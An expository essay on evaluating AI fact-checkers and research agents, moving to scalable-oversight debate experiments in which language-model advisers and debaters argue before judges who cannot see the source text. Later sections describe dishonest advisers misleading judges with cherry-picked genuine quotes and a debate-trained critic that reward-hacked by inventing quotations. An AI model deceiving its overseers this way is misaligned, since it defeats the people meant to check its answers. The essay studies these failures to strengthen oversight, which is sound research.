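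The 2025 claims date from January to December 2024, but Akhtar and colleagues note that the most widely used model, Qwen3, was probably trained on text written as late as March 2025. Its training data may include some of the fact-checks, and filtering search results by date cannot prevent that. The latest competition, described in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), had a winning score of 0.5455, but it tested claims that combine images and text, which AVeriTeC had left out.

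Scores are higher when only the verdicts count. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists results for several systems on 500 AVeriTeC claims, and the best chose the right verdict for 75.2% of them. A program that always answered "refuted" would have scored 61%, because fact-checkers mostly choose claims that look false. In 2021, fewer than 10% of the claims PolitiFact checked turned out to be right. The organisers warn that the labels relate only to the evidence annotators found and that the dataset is not intended for "truth-telling".

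### What it means to find no refutation

A program or a person will often search for a refutation and find none. This is some evidence that the claim is true, but only to the extent that the search would have found a refutation if the claim were false. Let p be the probability that somebody has published a refutation if the claim is false, and f the probability that the search finds it if it exists. Assume for simplicity that nobody publishes a convincing refutation of a true claim. The likelihood ratio for finding nothing is then

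1 ÷ (1 − p × f)

The numerator, 1, is the probability of finding no refutation if the claim is true, and the denominator is the probability of finding none if it is false.

A reader thinks a day-old rumour is 30% likely to be true. If it is false, there may be a 5% chance that somebody has already published a refutation and an 80% chance that a search would find it. If the reader searches and finds no refutation, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.04), or about 1.04, which raises the reader's estimate only from 30% to about 31%.

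Suppose a popular belief has been around for decades, and the reader also thinks it is 30% likely to be true. If it were a myth, somebody would almost certainly have debunked it by now, so let p be 95% and f be 90%. The ratio is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.855), or about 6.9, which raises the estimate to about 75%. The search finds no counter-evidence in either case, but this is substantial evidence only for the old belief.

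The quality of the search matters as much as the age of the claim. In the test on 20 claims, searches based on a program's questions found useful evidence for nine (45%), although annotators had shown that evidence existed. With f at 45%, finding no refutation of the old belief raises the estimate only to about 43%. Age also helps only if people cared enough to investigate the claim. An obscure claim may go unchallenged for a century because nobody has looked into it.

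The same reasoning explains why leaked evidence makes a test too easy. Every false claim in such a dataset has a published refutation, so p is close to 1. A program that does well on it may learn to treat the absence of a refutation as a sign that a claim is true. If someone then uses the program on rumours from the same morning, p may be close to 0, and the program will accept far too many false claims.

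Finding no support for a claim can also be informative. If vaccine makers really were going to kill half a million sharks, credible news organisations would probably have reported it eventually. Suppose that after some months there is an 80% chance that a true claim of this kind would have credible support that a search could find, and that a false one would have none. Finding no support then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 and lowers a 30% estimate that the claim is true to about 8%. On the first day, when the chance of finding support might be only 5%, the estimate falls only to 29%. Fact-checkers who reject a claim because they can find no evidence for it, as they did for five of the 75 claims, therefore have better reason to do so when it concerns a major event some months old than when it concerns a private conversation or something that happened yesterday.

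When a search finds nothing relevant on either side, the safest verdict for a new claim is "not enough evidence", but fact-checking systems don't always give it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* describes a test on 300 AVeriTeC claims with the relevant evidence removed, leaving only passages collected for other claims. The systems still gave a different verdict on 7 to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been right, because a model's training data can include a fact-check of the claim, but the passages didn't support them.

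Nobody has had time to refute a new rumour, so a verifier that accepts whatever it can't refute will accept it on the first day. People who invent rumours can take advantage of this. The verifier can instead find out the claimant's reason and investigate that straight away, as PolitiFact did when it looked into squalene.

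## Research reports with accurate citations and false claims

A biography or research report written by a language model may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so a single verdict on the whole text isn't very useful. Researchers instead split the text into small claims, check each one, and report the share that passes. They often call this share a factuality score, but what it measures depends on where the evidence comes from.

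### Splitting an answer into facts

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a widely used score of this kind. They split an answer into atomic facts, which are short sentences with one piece of information each, and check every fact against a chosen source. The score for an answer is

number of atomic facts that the source supports ÷ total number of atomic facts

A model's FActScore is the average over the questions it agrees to answer.

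The method was tested on biographies of 183 people, with Wikipedia as the source. It assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia mostly fit these assumptions, but a report on a disputed scientific question would not.

InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which answered from memory, scored 42.5% and 58.3%. PerplexityAI, which searched the web, scored 71.5%. All three did worse on less well-known people. PerplexityAI cited a source for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so the presence of a citation didn't help readers tell which sentences to believe.

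Min and colleagues argue that a statement's truthfulness should depend on a source its readers trust. Like the argument in *TRUE*, this is too strong as a claim about truth, but it accurately describes what the score measures.

In 2024, Wei and colleagues published SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE also splits an answer into facts, but a language model then checks them against Google results. The accompanying score, F1@K, also penalises answers that are too short. K is the number of facts readers would want. If K is 100, an answer with three facts, all supported, has 100% precision but 3% recall, so its combined score is about 6%.

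### One sentence, two corpora

In one of Min and colleagues' examples, PerplexityAI wrote that the 2014 film *Kick* won its director, Sajid Nadiadwala, "various debutant director awards". An annotator might split this into two facts, that *Kick* came out in 2014 and that it won him several awards for new directors.

Wikipedia is inconsistent about the awards. A sentence in its text almost exactly matches what PerplexityAI wrote, but a table lists only one such award. Min and colleagues concluded that the table was right and that the news article cited for Wikipedia's sentence didn't support it. The annotator had marked the claim about the awards as unsupported, so PerplexityAI's sentence would score 50% if Wikipedia supports the date.

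Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which retrieves passages from Wikipedia and uses a language model to label each fact true or false. It would probably retrieve the sentence, because the wording is so similar, and label the claim true, which would make the score 100%.

SAFE's verdict depends on what Google returns, even though the number of awards Nadiadwala has doesn't change. If most results copy Wikipedia's sentence, the model will probably accept the claim. If they include a full list of the film's awards, it may not.

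The choice of corpus often matters less than this. *FactAlign* (2024) used SAFE's procedure on 38 topics with Wikipedia in place of Google. Its counts of supported facts had a correlation of 0.93 with the original method's, and its counts of unsupported facts had a correlation of 0.82. Part of the correlation probably comes from length, since longer answers have more facts to count with either corpus. Google and Wikipedia are also likely to agree on well-known subjects, but the choice matters more for obscure, recent or disputed ones.

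### From biographies to research reports

The scores from 2023 are now out of date. OpenAI reports error rates between 0.6% and 5.7% for GPT-5 and other reasoning models on questions from FActScore and LongFact, the question set released with SAFE, when the models could browse the web. Questions from real users seem to be harder. OpenAI reports that on ChatGPT traffic, also with browsing, 4.5% of claims were incorrect for GPT-5's thinking model and 12.7% for the older o3.

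Researchers now often test deep research agents instead, and many of the scores they use depend on citations. One such score, FACT, is part of a set of research tasks called DeepResearch Bench. It uses a language model to judge whether each cited page supports its claim, as Onweller and colleagues' program does. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites FACT scores of 78% for OpenAI's research agent and 94% for Claude with search. It also cites DRACO, a newer test based on 100 tasks from Perplexity's users. DRACO scores citations and factual accuracy separately, and the best system reached 65% on citations and 68% on accuracy.

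Separate scores are useful because a claim can fail one test and pass the other. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes a financial report that described Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys as a $35 billion deal. Other sources confirmed this, but the researchers could not find the cited page. They concluded from an internet archive that it had never existed, which is likely but not certain, since the archive doesn't save every page. In another case, a report stated that the British competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the official page it cited gave the date as 3 November.

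FACT should reject both claims, although the one about Synopsys is true. FACT can't detect a false claim if the report accurately cites a real page that makes it.

### Fifteen true claims and their false counterparts

Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, tested this weakness directly and compared FACT with their own score, which uses independent searches. Their program picks the 30 most important factual claims in a report and writes search queries that leave out the claimed answer. To check whether inflation dropped to 2%, for example, it would search for "current inflation rate", because searching for the claim itself would tend to return pages that agree with it.

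A language model goes through the results twice, first for passages that confirm the claim and then for passages that contradict it. It labels each claim supported, partially supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The factuality score is

(S + 0.5 × P) ÷ (S + P + C)

S, P and C are the numbers of supported, partially supported and contradicted claims. Unverifiable claims don't count toward the score. If the program finds six of a report's 30 claims supported and two contradicted, and can't verify the other 22, the report scores 75%.

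For the test, the researchers wrote 15 pairs of claims. Each pair had one true claim and one false claim, each with a page that supported it.

| Topic | True version | False version |
|---|---|---|
| Oil changes | Modern cars on synthetic oil can go 7,500 to 10,000 miles between changes | Engine oil must be changed every 3,000 miles |
| The brain | People use virtually all of their brain every day | Most people use only 10% of their brain |
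| Knuckle cracking | It has no known link to arthritis | It can wear away cartilage and raise the risk of arthritis |
| Bitcoin | Illicit activity is under 1% of cryptocurrency transaction volume | About 46% of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity |

In one experiment, FACT and DREAM scored batches of 15 claims in which true claims were gradually replaced with false counterparts. FACT's score stayed at about 100% even when every claim was false. DREAM's factuality score fell almost in proportion to the increase in false claims.

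FACT's result follows almost entirely from the design, because the researchers chose pages that would support the false claims. It shows that a report can have a perfect citation score and contain nothing true, but not how often this happens. The judge may also have been too lenient in at least one case. The citation for the claim that the Moon landings were staged is a *Time* page, which presumably describes the conspiracy theory without endorsing it. A strict judge would have rejected that page, just as GopherCite's raters should have rejected the page with Red Bull's slogan.

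DREAM's result is more informative, but many of the false claims are famous myths that people have been debunking for years, so a search is very likely to find a refutation. If a report gives the wrong revenue for a small company, probably nobody has published a correction.

Some of the pairs are also debatable. One of the "false" claims is that warming may not be as catastrophic as models predict, which is too hedged to be simply false. The two claims about illegal payments don't strictly contradict each other, because one is based on a count of bitcoin transactions and the other on volume across all cryptocurrencies. The researchers treat the 46% figure, from a 2019 study, as out of date.

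### Outdated reports

A page can also support a claim that was true when the page was written but is now false. Ben Avraham and colleagues chose 20 questions with answers that change quickly, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States. For each question, a research agent wrote one report with current information (December 2025), one using only pages from before January 2025, and one using only pages from before January 2024.

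They scored these reports for coverage of key information. An agent first searches the web for the essential facts and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the report gives TikTok's current deadline as 23 January 2026. The score is the percentage of questions answered yes. For comparison, they used RACE, another DeepResearch Bench score, in which a language model writes the criteria without searching the web. One RACE criterion was whether the report gave the exact initial deadline and explained possible extensions, so an outdated report could meet it.

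| Latest information in the report | Key-information coverage | RACE comprehensiveness | RACE insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 79.35 | 50.02 | 50.54 |
| Before January 2025 | 44.80 | 50.04 | 48.78 |
| Before January 2024 | 22.34 | 44.81 | 41.68 |

A new pope took office in May 2025. On a question about the current pope and his policies, the reports from before 2025 scored zero for coverage but got higher RACE scores for comprehensiveness than the current report. On two other questions, about the supply of GLP-1 drugs and predicting protein structures, the report from before January 2025 had better coverage than the current one.

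These coverage scores measure something closer to completeness of evidence, not factuality. A report that never mentions TikTok's deadline loses the same points as one that gives the wrong date. The older reports were also bound to miss some questions, because an agent wrote the questions using information from December 2025. An outdated report can cite accurate pages throughout and still omit a recent event that would overturn its conclusion.

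The researchers also tested whether evaluators could detect faulty reasoning. For each of ten questions, they had an agent use the same sources to write one sound report and one with faults such as circular reasoning and cherry-picked evidence. An agent that checked the reasoning with its own searches scored the flawed reports about 40% lower on average than the sound ones. RACE scored them about 9% lower and rated several of them above the sound versions.

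### Three research agents compared

Ben Avraham and colleagues then used DREAM to compare three open-source research agents on 231 questions.

| Agent | Citation score | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 15.92 | 44.64 |
| Smolagents Open Deep Research | 4.78 | 58.15 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 1.03 | 55.09 |

The agent with the best citation score had the worst factuality score, but its citations weren't accurate. The citation score is the harmonic mean of the share of claims that have a citation and the share of those citations that support the claim, so it is low if either share is low. An agent would score about 16 if it cited sources for 80% of its claims and only 9% of those citations supported the claim, and about 17 if it cited sources for 10% of its claims and half of those citations supported the claim.

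LangChain's agent was like the first of these. It cited sources for roughly 75 to 80% of its claims, but the sources supported only about 10 to 20% of the claims they were attached to. The other two agents rarely cited anything, but their citations were more often right. An agent can therefore score well for citing often while its citations and claims are both poor. Onweller and colleagues found a similar pattern among commercial models. GPT-5 Mini produced the most citations, but the cited pages supported only 39% of its sentences, the lowest figure among those models.

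Three agents are too few to establish a relationship between citations and truth, and they use different language models. The researchers, most of them at Amazon Web Services, designed both the tests and the scores that did well on them. They had people rate the questions behind the coverage and reasoning scores, but tested the factuality score against known answers only with the 15 pairs. Replacing the judge with two other language models on one set of questions didn't change the factuality ranking. The ranking is therefore less likely to depend on the choice of judge, but all three judges could make the same mistake.

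### Whether a wider search is only another support check

FACT compares a claim with the page that a report cites, and DREAM compares it with pages from a search. Someone could object that DREAM's check is still just a support check with a larger corpus, since neither program compares the claim directly with what it describes.

The objection describes the procedure correctly. Ben Avraham and colleagues write that their score measures "extrinsic empirical truth", but other researchers define their verdicts more modestly. *OpenFC* (2026), which trains programs to check claims on the open web, reserves "refuted" mainly for claims that the best available evidence contradicts. *ElementCheck* (2026), a newer method for scoring long answers, explicitly bases its verdicts on Google search results. The labels in DREAM's 15 pairs also depend on sources that the researchers trusted; for example, the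 "true" claim about how much energy a Google search uses cites Google.

People can test some claims more directly, for example by standing on the platform at 22:40 or redoing a calculation. But most claims in a research report are about things that happened somewhere else or some time ago, and people can check them only from records and testimony. Courts and historians work this way too, so if the objection meant that a search could never be evidence of truth, it would also rule out most of their work.

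A better way to compare the two checks is to ask how likely each is to give the same result if the claim is false. Suppose a writer looking for support would find a supporting page for 99% of true claims and 90% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1.1, and a reader who thinks a claim is 30% likely to be true should raise that estimate only to 32% after seeing the citation. Suppose instead that a neutral search returns mostly supporting pages for 85% of true claims and 15% of false ones. The ratio is then about 5.7, and the estimate rises to 71%. Both are support checks, but the neutral search provides much stronger evidence because the writer didn't choose the pages.

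This advantage depends on how the program uses the results. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), a model with web search decides whether the main claim of a document is real or misinformation. The model is instructed to prefer "real" if it finds a real source that materially supports the claim. Each of DREAM's false claims has a page that supports it, so this model would probably judge many of them real. DREAM's program also looks for pages that contradict the claim and weighs them against the pages that support it.

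A wider search can also find newer evidence and reveal disagreements between sources, but these disagreements help only if the program reports them. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* has a separate label, "conflict missed", for agents that combine conflicting sources into one conclusion without mentioning the conflict. *ElementCheck* uses the same label, "not enough evidence", for claims that sources disagree about and claims that nothing can verify, so readers can't tell the two apart.

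The reason sources disagree also matters. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) separates cases where the answer changed over time from cases where some sources are wrong or misleading. If a train time has changed, the program should follow the newest official source, but in the case of Guttenberg's given names, the newest articles contained the mistake.

A wide search can still fail if nobody has published the right answer or the search engine doesn't find it. It can also fail if the sources are too unreliable, if they copied one another, or if somebody planted them. The verifier in *LongSearchEval* (2026) reads all the cited pages together but doesn't prefer official or primary sources unless the task requires it. *DEER* (2025) instead rates a source's reliability separately from whether it supports the claim, and treats personal blogs and social media posts as unreliable.

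Checking claims against evidence can become more accurate even when no one compares the claims directly with the world. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level training to judge claims of the kind found in research reports, including a hidden set with known answers. Working without help, the specialists were right about only 60.8% of the hidden set. The researchers then let programs challenge the existing labels, but only by submitting evidence. Experts decided each dispute with that evidence in front of them, and after four rounds, accuracy on the hidden set had risen to 90.9%.

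*CompareDR* (2026) uses a judge that gives separate verdicts on whether the original citation supports a claim and whether all the evidence supports it. Other sources can't change the verdict on the citation, so the claim about Synopsys could fail the first test and pass the second.

### Judges without a reference

Even a wide search only checks support. A possible alternative is to ask several language models whether a claim is true and trust them when they agree. Zhou and Lin (2026) tested this in *JuryProbe* with a panel of three small models from different companies. They changed a number or a name in true claims from FEVER. One altered claim gave the release date of the film *Pacific Rim* as 14 July 2013 instead of 12 July. Each model judged each claim first from memory and then with a trusted reference.

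The researchers focused on altered claims that a stronger model, GPT-4o, could recognise as false. Without a reference, the three judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of the claims with a changed number and 3.1% of those with a changed name. If the judges' errors had been independent, these figures would have been about 5% and 0.2%. With the reference, the judges never unanimously accepted an altered claim.

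When judges have no reference to check, their agreement can be weak evidence that a claim is true. The three judges unanimously accepted 27.3% of the true claims about numbers and 20.1% of the altered ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, so their agreement would raise a 50% estimate that a claim is true only to about 58%. Models trained on similar text may share gaps in their knowledge. A rule that triggers more checking only when the judges disagree would miss the altered claims they all accept.

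The judges scored perfectly with references partly because the task was simple, as Zhou and Lin acknowledge. The altered claims differed from the references by a word or a number, so the judges only had to compare two short texts. One claim was that Steve Jobs was born on 28 October 1955, which the reference gave as Bill Gates's date of birth. Two people can share a date of birth, so the reference didn't contradict the claim. The judges were right to reject the claim only because the reference didn't support it.

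In a harder test, the researchers used 190 scientific claims that published studies contradict, and supplied the abstracts of those studies as references. With these references, the number of claims that all three judges accepted fell from 10 to none, although individual judges still accepted between 2 and 6%. A panel of larger models did no better without references, unanimously accepting 21 claims.

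Zhou and Lin also tried imperfect references, using a basic keyword search that returned one or three sentences. The search found relevant evidence for fewer than half of the false claims. When the panel rechecked the claims it had accepted by majority vote, the share of false claims that passed fell from 21% to about 2%, but the share of true claims fell too, from 60% to about 30%. When the search found nothing useful, the judges mostly rejected the claim, whether it was true or false.

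These results are a good argument for support checks, provided that the reference is right, as Zhou and Lin assumed.

Even a correct reference can make judges worse at finding some errors. The researchers also tested claims that contradicted themselves, which a judge can reject without outside information. The panel accepted about 1% of these claims when it had no reference and 14% when it had one. The judges may have found part of the claim in the reference and overlooked the contradiction in the rest.

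## Debates about a hidden text and the use of genuine quotes to mislead

A correct reference helps a judge only if the judge can read the relevant part. If someone else chooses what to quote, genuine quotes can still mislead the judge. Menick and colleagues raised this problem with GopherCite's quotes and suggested that a second model could challenge the cherry-picked ones. Several teams have since tested such challenges in experiments where the judge can't open the source and software checks that quotes match it word for word.

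### A judge who has not read the story

The first attempts to help judges with opposing arguments failed. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges a question about a long text, with one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't make judges more accurate, and neither did adding a round of counter-arguments in the follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). These judges could also skim the text for 90 seconds. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) suspect that this led them to pay little attention to the arguments.

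In their own experiment, Michael and colleagues hid the whole text from the judges. They used hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. General knowledge was little help to the judges because the stories are invented. Two debaters who could read the story each defended one answer, writing up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted the quotations in yellow to show that they were word for word. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to end the debate.

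Other judges questioned a single adviser, called a consultant, who had to argue for the right answer in half the sessions and the wrong one in the other half. The consultant had twice as much space per turn as each debater. The 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 sessions with one adviser and no opponent. Advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Judges with one adviser did worse even though they saw more genuine text from the story. Advisers revealed 5.8% of it on average, and pairs of debaters revealed 3.5%.

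The researchers also examined every mistake. With one adviser, the most common problem was that the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser (52% of mistakes). In debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater didn't use important evidence (46%). Each percentage comes from only about 25 mistakes. The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, because the sessions with one adviser began several months after the debates.

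Each judge's score depended on the probability they gave to the right answer, with a small deduction for each extra round. A judge who gave each answer 50% and stopped at once would have scored −1. Judges of debates averaged −0.89, but judges with one adviser averaged −1.24, so they would have scored better by ignoring the adviser and giving each answer 50%. The deduction for extra rounds explains part of the difference, but the scoring rule also heavily penalises judges who are confident and wrong.

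### Pashkov and the Cubans

In one of the stories, *The Cool War*, a Russian spy called Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cuban agents in Stockholm. The question is why he did it. The right answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong answer is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. Before the sale, Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States," which seems to confirm the wrong answer.

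An adviser who had to defend the wrong answer quoted this line repeatedly. The judge was suspicious and asked what a dishonest debater would quote for the other answer. The adviser admitted that the Cubans were later arrested with a cache of arms but left out the line shortly afterwards in which they complain of being "framed by a fat little Russian". The adviser had also quoted a passage where Pashkov pockets the Cubans' invoice, but not the one showing where he left it. The judge then asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, which didn't help. The judge gave the wrong answer a 60% probability, remarking that the adviser might be hiding evidence.

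In a debate on the same question, the judge read the same line about disturbance and at first gave the wrong answer 70%. But the opponent had already quoted the Cubans' complaint, and then showed that Pashkov describes himself as short and fat. Next, the opponent quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves the invoice on the front seat of a stolen car, and another in which a guard reports finding the car with the invoice in it. The judge ended with 99% on the right answer.

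The line about disturbance was genuine in both sessions, and the other passages don't contradict it. But they support a better explanation of the sale, in which the line is something a salesman says to customers whom he is about to frame. In terms of defeasible reasoning, the quotation supported a conclusion about Pashkov's motive, and the other passages defeated that support.

Michael and colleagues label these transcripts as cherry-picked. The transcripts show how a quotation can mislead and how an opponent can correct it, but not how often either happens.

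### Language models as debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models and used questions from the same collection. Their software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly, and they told judges to trust only verified quotations. Each session had three rounds. For the main tests, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers' program picked the most persuasive.

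The table gives the share of right answers in both studies. A dash means that the researchers didn't test judges without help.

| Debaters or adviser | Judges | No help | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

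The exception is GPT-4 in 2023, which was poor at both debating and advising. As a debater it kept repeating quotations, and as an adviser it was unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it argued for the right answer.

As Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. But making the single adviser more persuasive reduced judges' accuracy.

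They also tested how much the quotations mattered, using a language model as the judge. The judge did worse when it saw arguments without quotations, and best when it saw quotations without arguments. So although a genuine quotation can mislead, arguments without quotations misled these judges more easily. Language models also sometimes believed unverified quotations, despite being instructed not to.

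Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the comparison with Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 as debater and adviser and four language models as judges. They used nine sets of questions, three of them about a text that the judge couldn't see. On those three, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than with no help. But every judge did best when it could read the text itself. Debate is therefore a substitute for reading the source, useful when the source is too long or too difficult for the judge.

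Kenton and colleagues point out that the single adviser is a weak baseline in these experiments because it has to defend a wrong answer half the time. Real advisers usually try to be right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people who decide whether to accept one model's answer are in much the same position as these judges, except that nobody has told the model which answer to defend.

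Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at the sessions in which the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself. For questions about hidden texts, that answer was right 88% of the time. In these sessions, judges with one adviser were more accurate overall than judges of debates. But the adviser convinced them equally often whether it was right or wrong, so a judge's approval had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and gave no further evidence that the answer was right. Judges noticed the model's wrong answers much more often when an opponent argued against them. A single adviser may be good enough for someone who cares about average accuracy, but someone trying to catch the other 12% needs an opponent.

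### Debates without a hidden text

Results are less consistent when nobody has a text to quote from. In Kenton and colleagues' other six sets of questions, which covered subjects such as mathematics and logic, judges still did better with debates than with a single adviser, but little or no better than when they answered alone.

People seem to benefit more from debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from one adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3%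 to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference.

That is a real improvement, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing and is well below the 84% and 88% in the experiments with verified quotations. The lack of quotations may explain part of the gap. Carro and colleagues also chose subjects on which many judges were already wrong, whereas nobody has a prior opinion about Pashkov. Among the language models they tested as judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, although the fall could be due to chance. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports another weakness, that a debater can win by exploiting a judge's biases.

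Debaters without a quotation checker can also invent evidence. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that when models were trained through debates about mathematics, a critic routinely made up quotations instead of examining the mathematics, and easily swayed the judge. Khan and colleagues had earlier written that without verified evidence, a debater on the wrong side could invent a different story in which its answer is correct.

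### One study out of twenty

An adviser with a long story can usually find a line that suits either answer. An advocate with a large collection of research can do the same, and in that case we can calculate how much this selection weakens the evidence.

Suppose 20 teams have each tested whether a supplement improves memory. If it has no effect, each study still has a 5% chance of finding one by accident. If it works, each study has an 80% chance of detecting that. A reader who picks one study at random and sees a positive result has a likelihood ratio of

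0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16

A reader who thought the claim 30% likely should now think it about 87% likely.

Now suppose that the manufacturer picks the study. If the supplement doesn't work, the chance that at least one of the 20 studies is positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If the product works, at least one study will almost certainly be positive. The manufacturer shows the reader a positive study whenever there is one, so the reader is only about 1.6 times (1 ÷ 0.64) as likely to see one if the product works as if it doesn't. Seeing one should therefore raise the reader's estimate that the product works from 30% to only about 40%, even if the study is honest and the manufacturer quotes it exactly.

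Asking for more positive studies helps only if the advocate has a small collection to choose from. If the reader insists on three and the advocate has 20 studies, the ratio rises to about 13, because an ineffective supplement would produce at least three positive results only 7.5% of the time. With 100 studies, it would do so 88% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.1. A report with three citations looks the same in both cases. AVeriTeC's annotators can give such a claim the verdict "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" only if they find some of the studies that the advocate left out.

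### Making silence count against the adviser

Economists study this problem as a disclosure game, in which an informed party can withhold evidence but can't forge it. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that a sceptical listener can sometimes force that party to reveal everything.

Suppose every used car has an inspection certificate with a grade from 1 to 5. All grades are equally common, and a car is worth £1,000 per grade. Sellers can hide the certificate but not alter it. If buyers paid the average of £3,000 for any car without a visible certificate, sellers with a 4 or 5 would show theirs. The remaining cars would be worth £2,000 on average, so buyers would lower their offer, and sellers with a 3 would do better by showing their certificates too. That would leave only grades 1 and 2, worth £1,500 on average, so sellers with a 2 would also show theirs. In the end, only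 sellers with a 1 would hide their certificates, and buyers would know that a hidden certificate means a grade of 1.

The same attitude works on the supplement manufacturer if the reader knows there are 20 studies. A reader who receives one positive study should assume that the other 19 were negative. The chance of exactly one positive result in 20 is 38% if the supplement doesn't work and less than one in a trillion if it does, so the single positive study is overwhelming evidence against the supplement. A manufacturer whose product works can avoid this conclusion by showing all its positive studies, of which there would be about 16.

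This argument holds only if the party has the evidence, can easily show it, and cannot forge it. The listener must also know that the evidence exists and which conclusion the party wants, and must be willing to assume the worst about anything missing.

The listener often doesn't know what evidence the speaker has. Suppose 50 out of 100 cars were never inspected, and buyers can't tell which ones. These 50 cars have no certificate and are worth £3,000 on average. Another 20 have certificates with a grade of 1 or 2 and are worth £1,500 on average. If the owners of these 20 hide their certificates, the 70 cars without a visible certificate are worth about £2,570 on average, so sensible buyers will pay that much for one. A seller with a 3 still gains by showing the certificate, but a seller with a 1 or 2 does better by hiding it. Even buyers who are as sceptical as they reasonably can be overpay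 for the worst cars and underpay honest sellers who have no certificate to show.

The judge who questioned the adviser about Pashkov had the same difficulty. The judge suspected that the adviser was hiding something, but couldn't ask about a stolen car without knowing that the story had one. Leaving something out wasn't suspicious in itself, because the limit on quotations meant that even an honest adviser could show only a small part of the story.

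### What an opponent adds

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition can replace the listener's scepticism if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. This requires that, whenever the listener is about to reach a wrong conclusion, some informed party prefers the right one and can prove it. The listener then doesn't need to know what evidence exists or how to interpret silence. A debate in which each side defends a different answer creates this opposition by design, which is why the debater defending the right answer brought up the stolen car without being asked.

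Real-world interests are often less opposed. Two manufacturers of memory supplements may argue about whose product is better, but neither wants to mention a study that found no supplement of this kind works.

The opponent also needs enough room to present the evidence, because giving each side equal space can hide how many studies support each side. Suppose a critic of the supplement can read the same 20 studies, but each side may show only one. If the supplement works, there is a 99% chance that at least one study failed to detect the effect, so the judge will almost always see one study on each side. If it doesn't work, the judge will see the same thing 64% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5, almost the same as when the judge hears only the manufacturer. If both sides can show all their studies, the judge sees about 16 positive studies and four negative ones if the supplement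 works, and about one positive and 19 negative if it doesn't.

Much of the benefit of debate in the experiments seems to come from hearing evidence that the other side chose, and less from the exchange that follows. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect from cutting debates from three rounds to one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a simpler method called double consultancy, in which the judge hears an adviser for each answer but the advisers don't respond to each other. In an earlier study, this was the strongest alternative to debate tested. Human debates may be different, since the judge in the debate about Pashkov changed sides only after further questions. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges had stopped after a single round in a quarter of the debates they got wrong.

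### When the opponent misses the omission

An opponent can supply missing evidence only after noticing that it is missing. When two copies of GPT-4 debated a question about Pashkov, both quoted the line about disturbance. The copy defending the right answer argued that Pashkov wanted a diversion and mentioned the stolen car and the invoice, but it never quoted the Cubans' complaint that a Russian had framed them. The judge called the debate "circular" and ended only 65% confident in the right answer.

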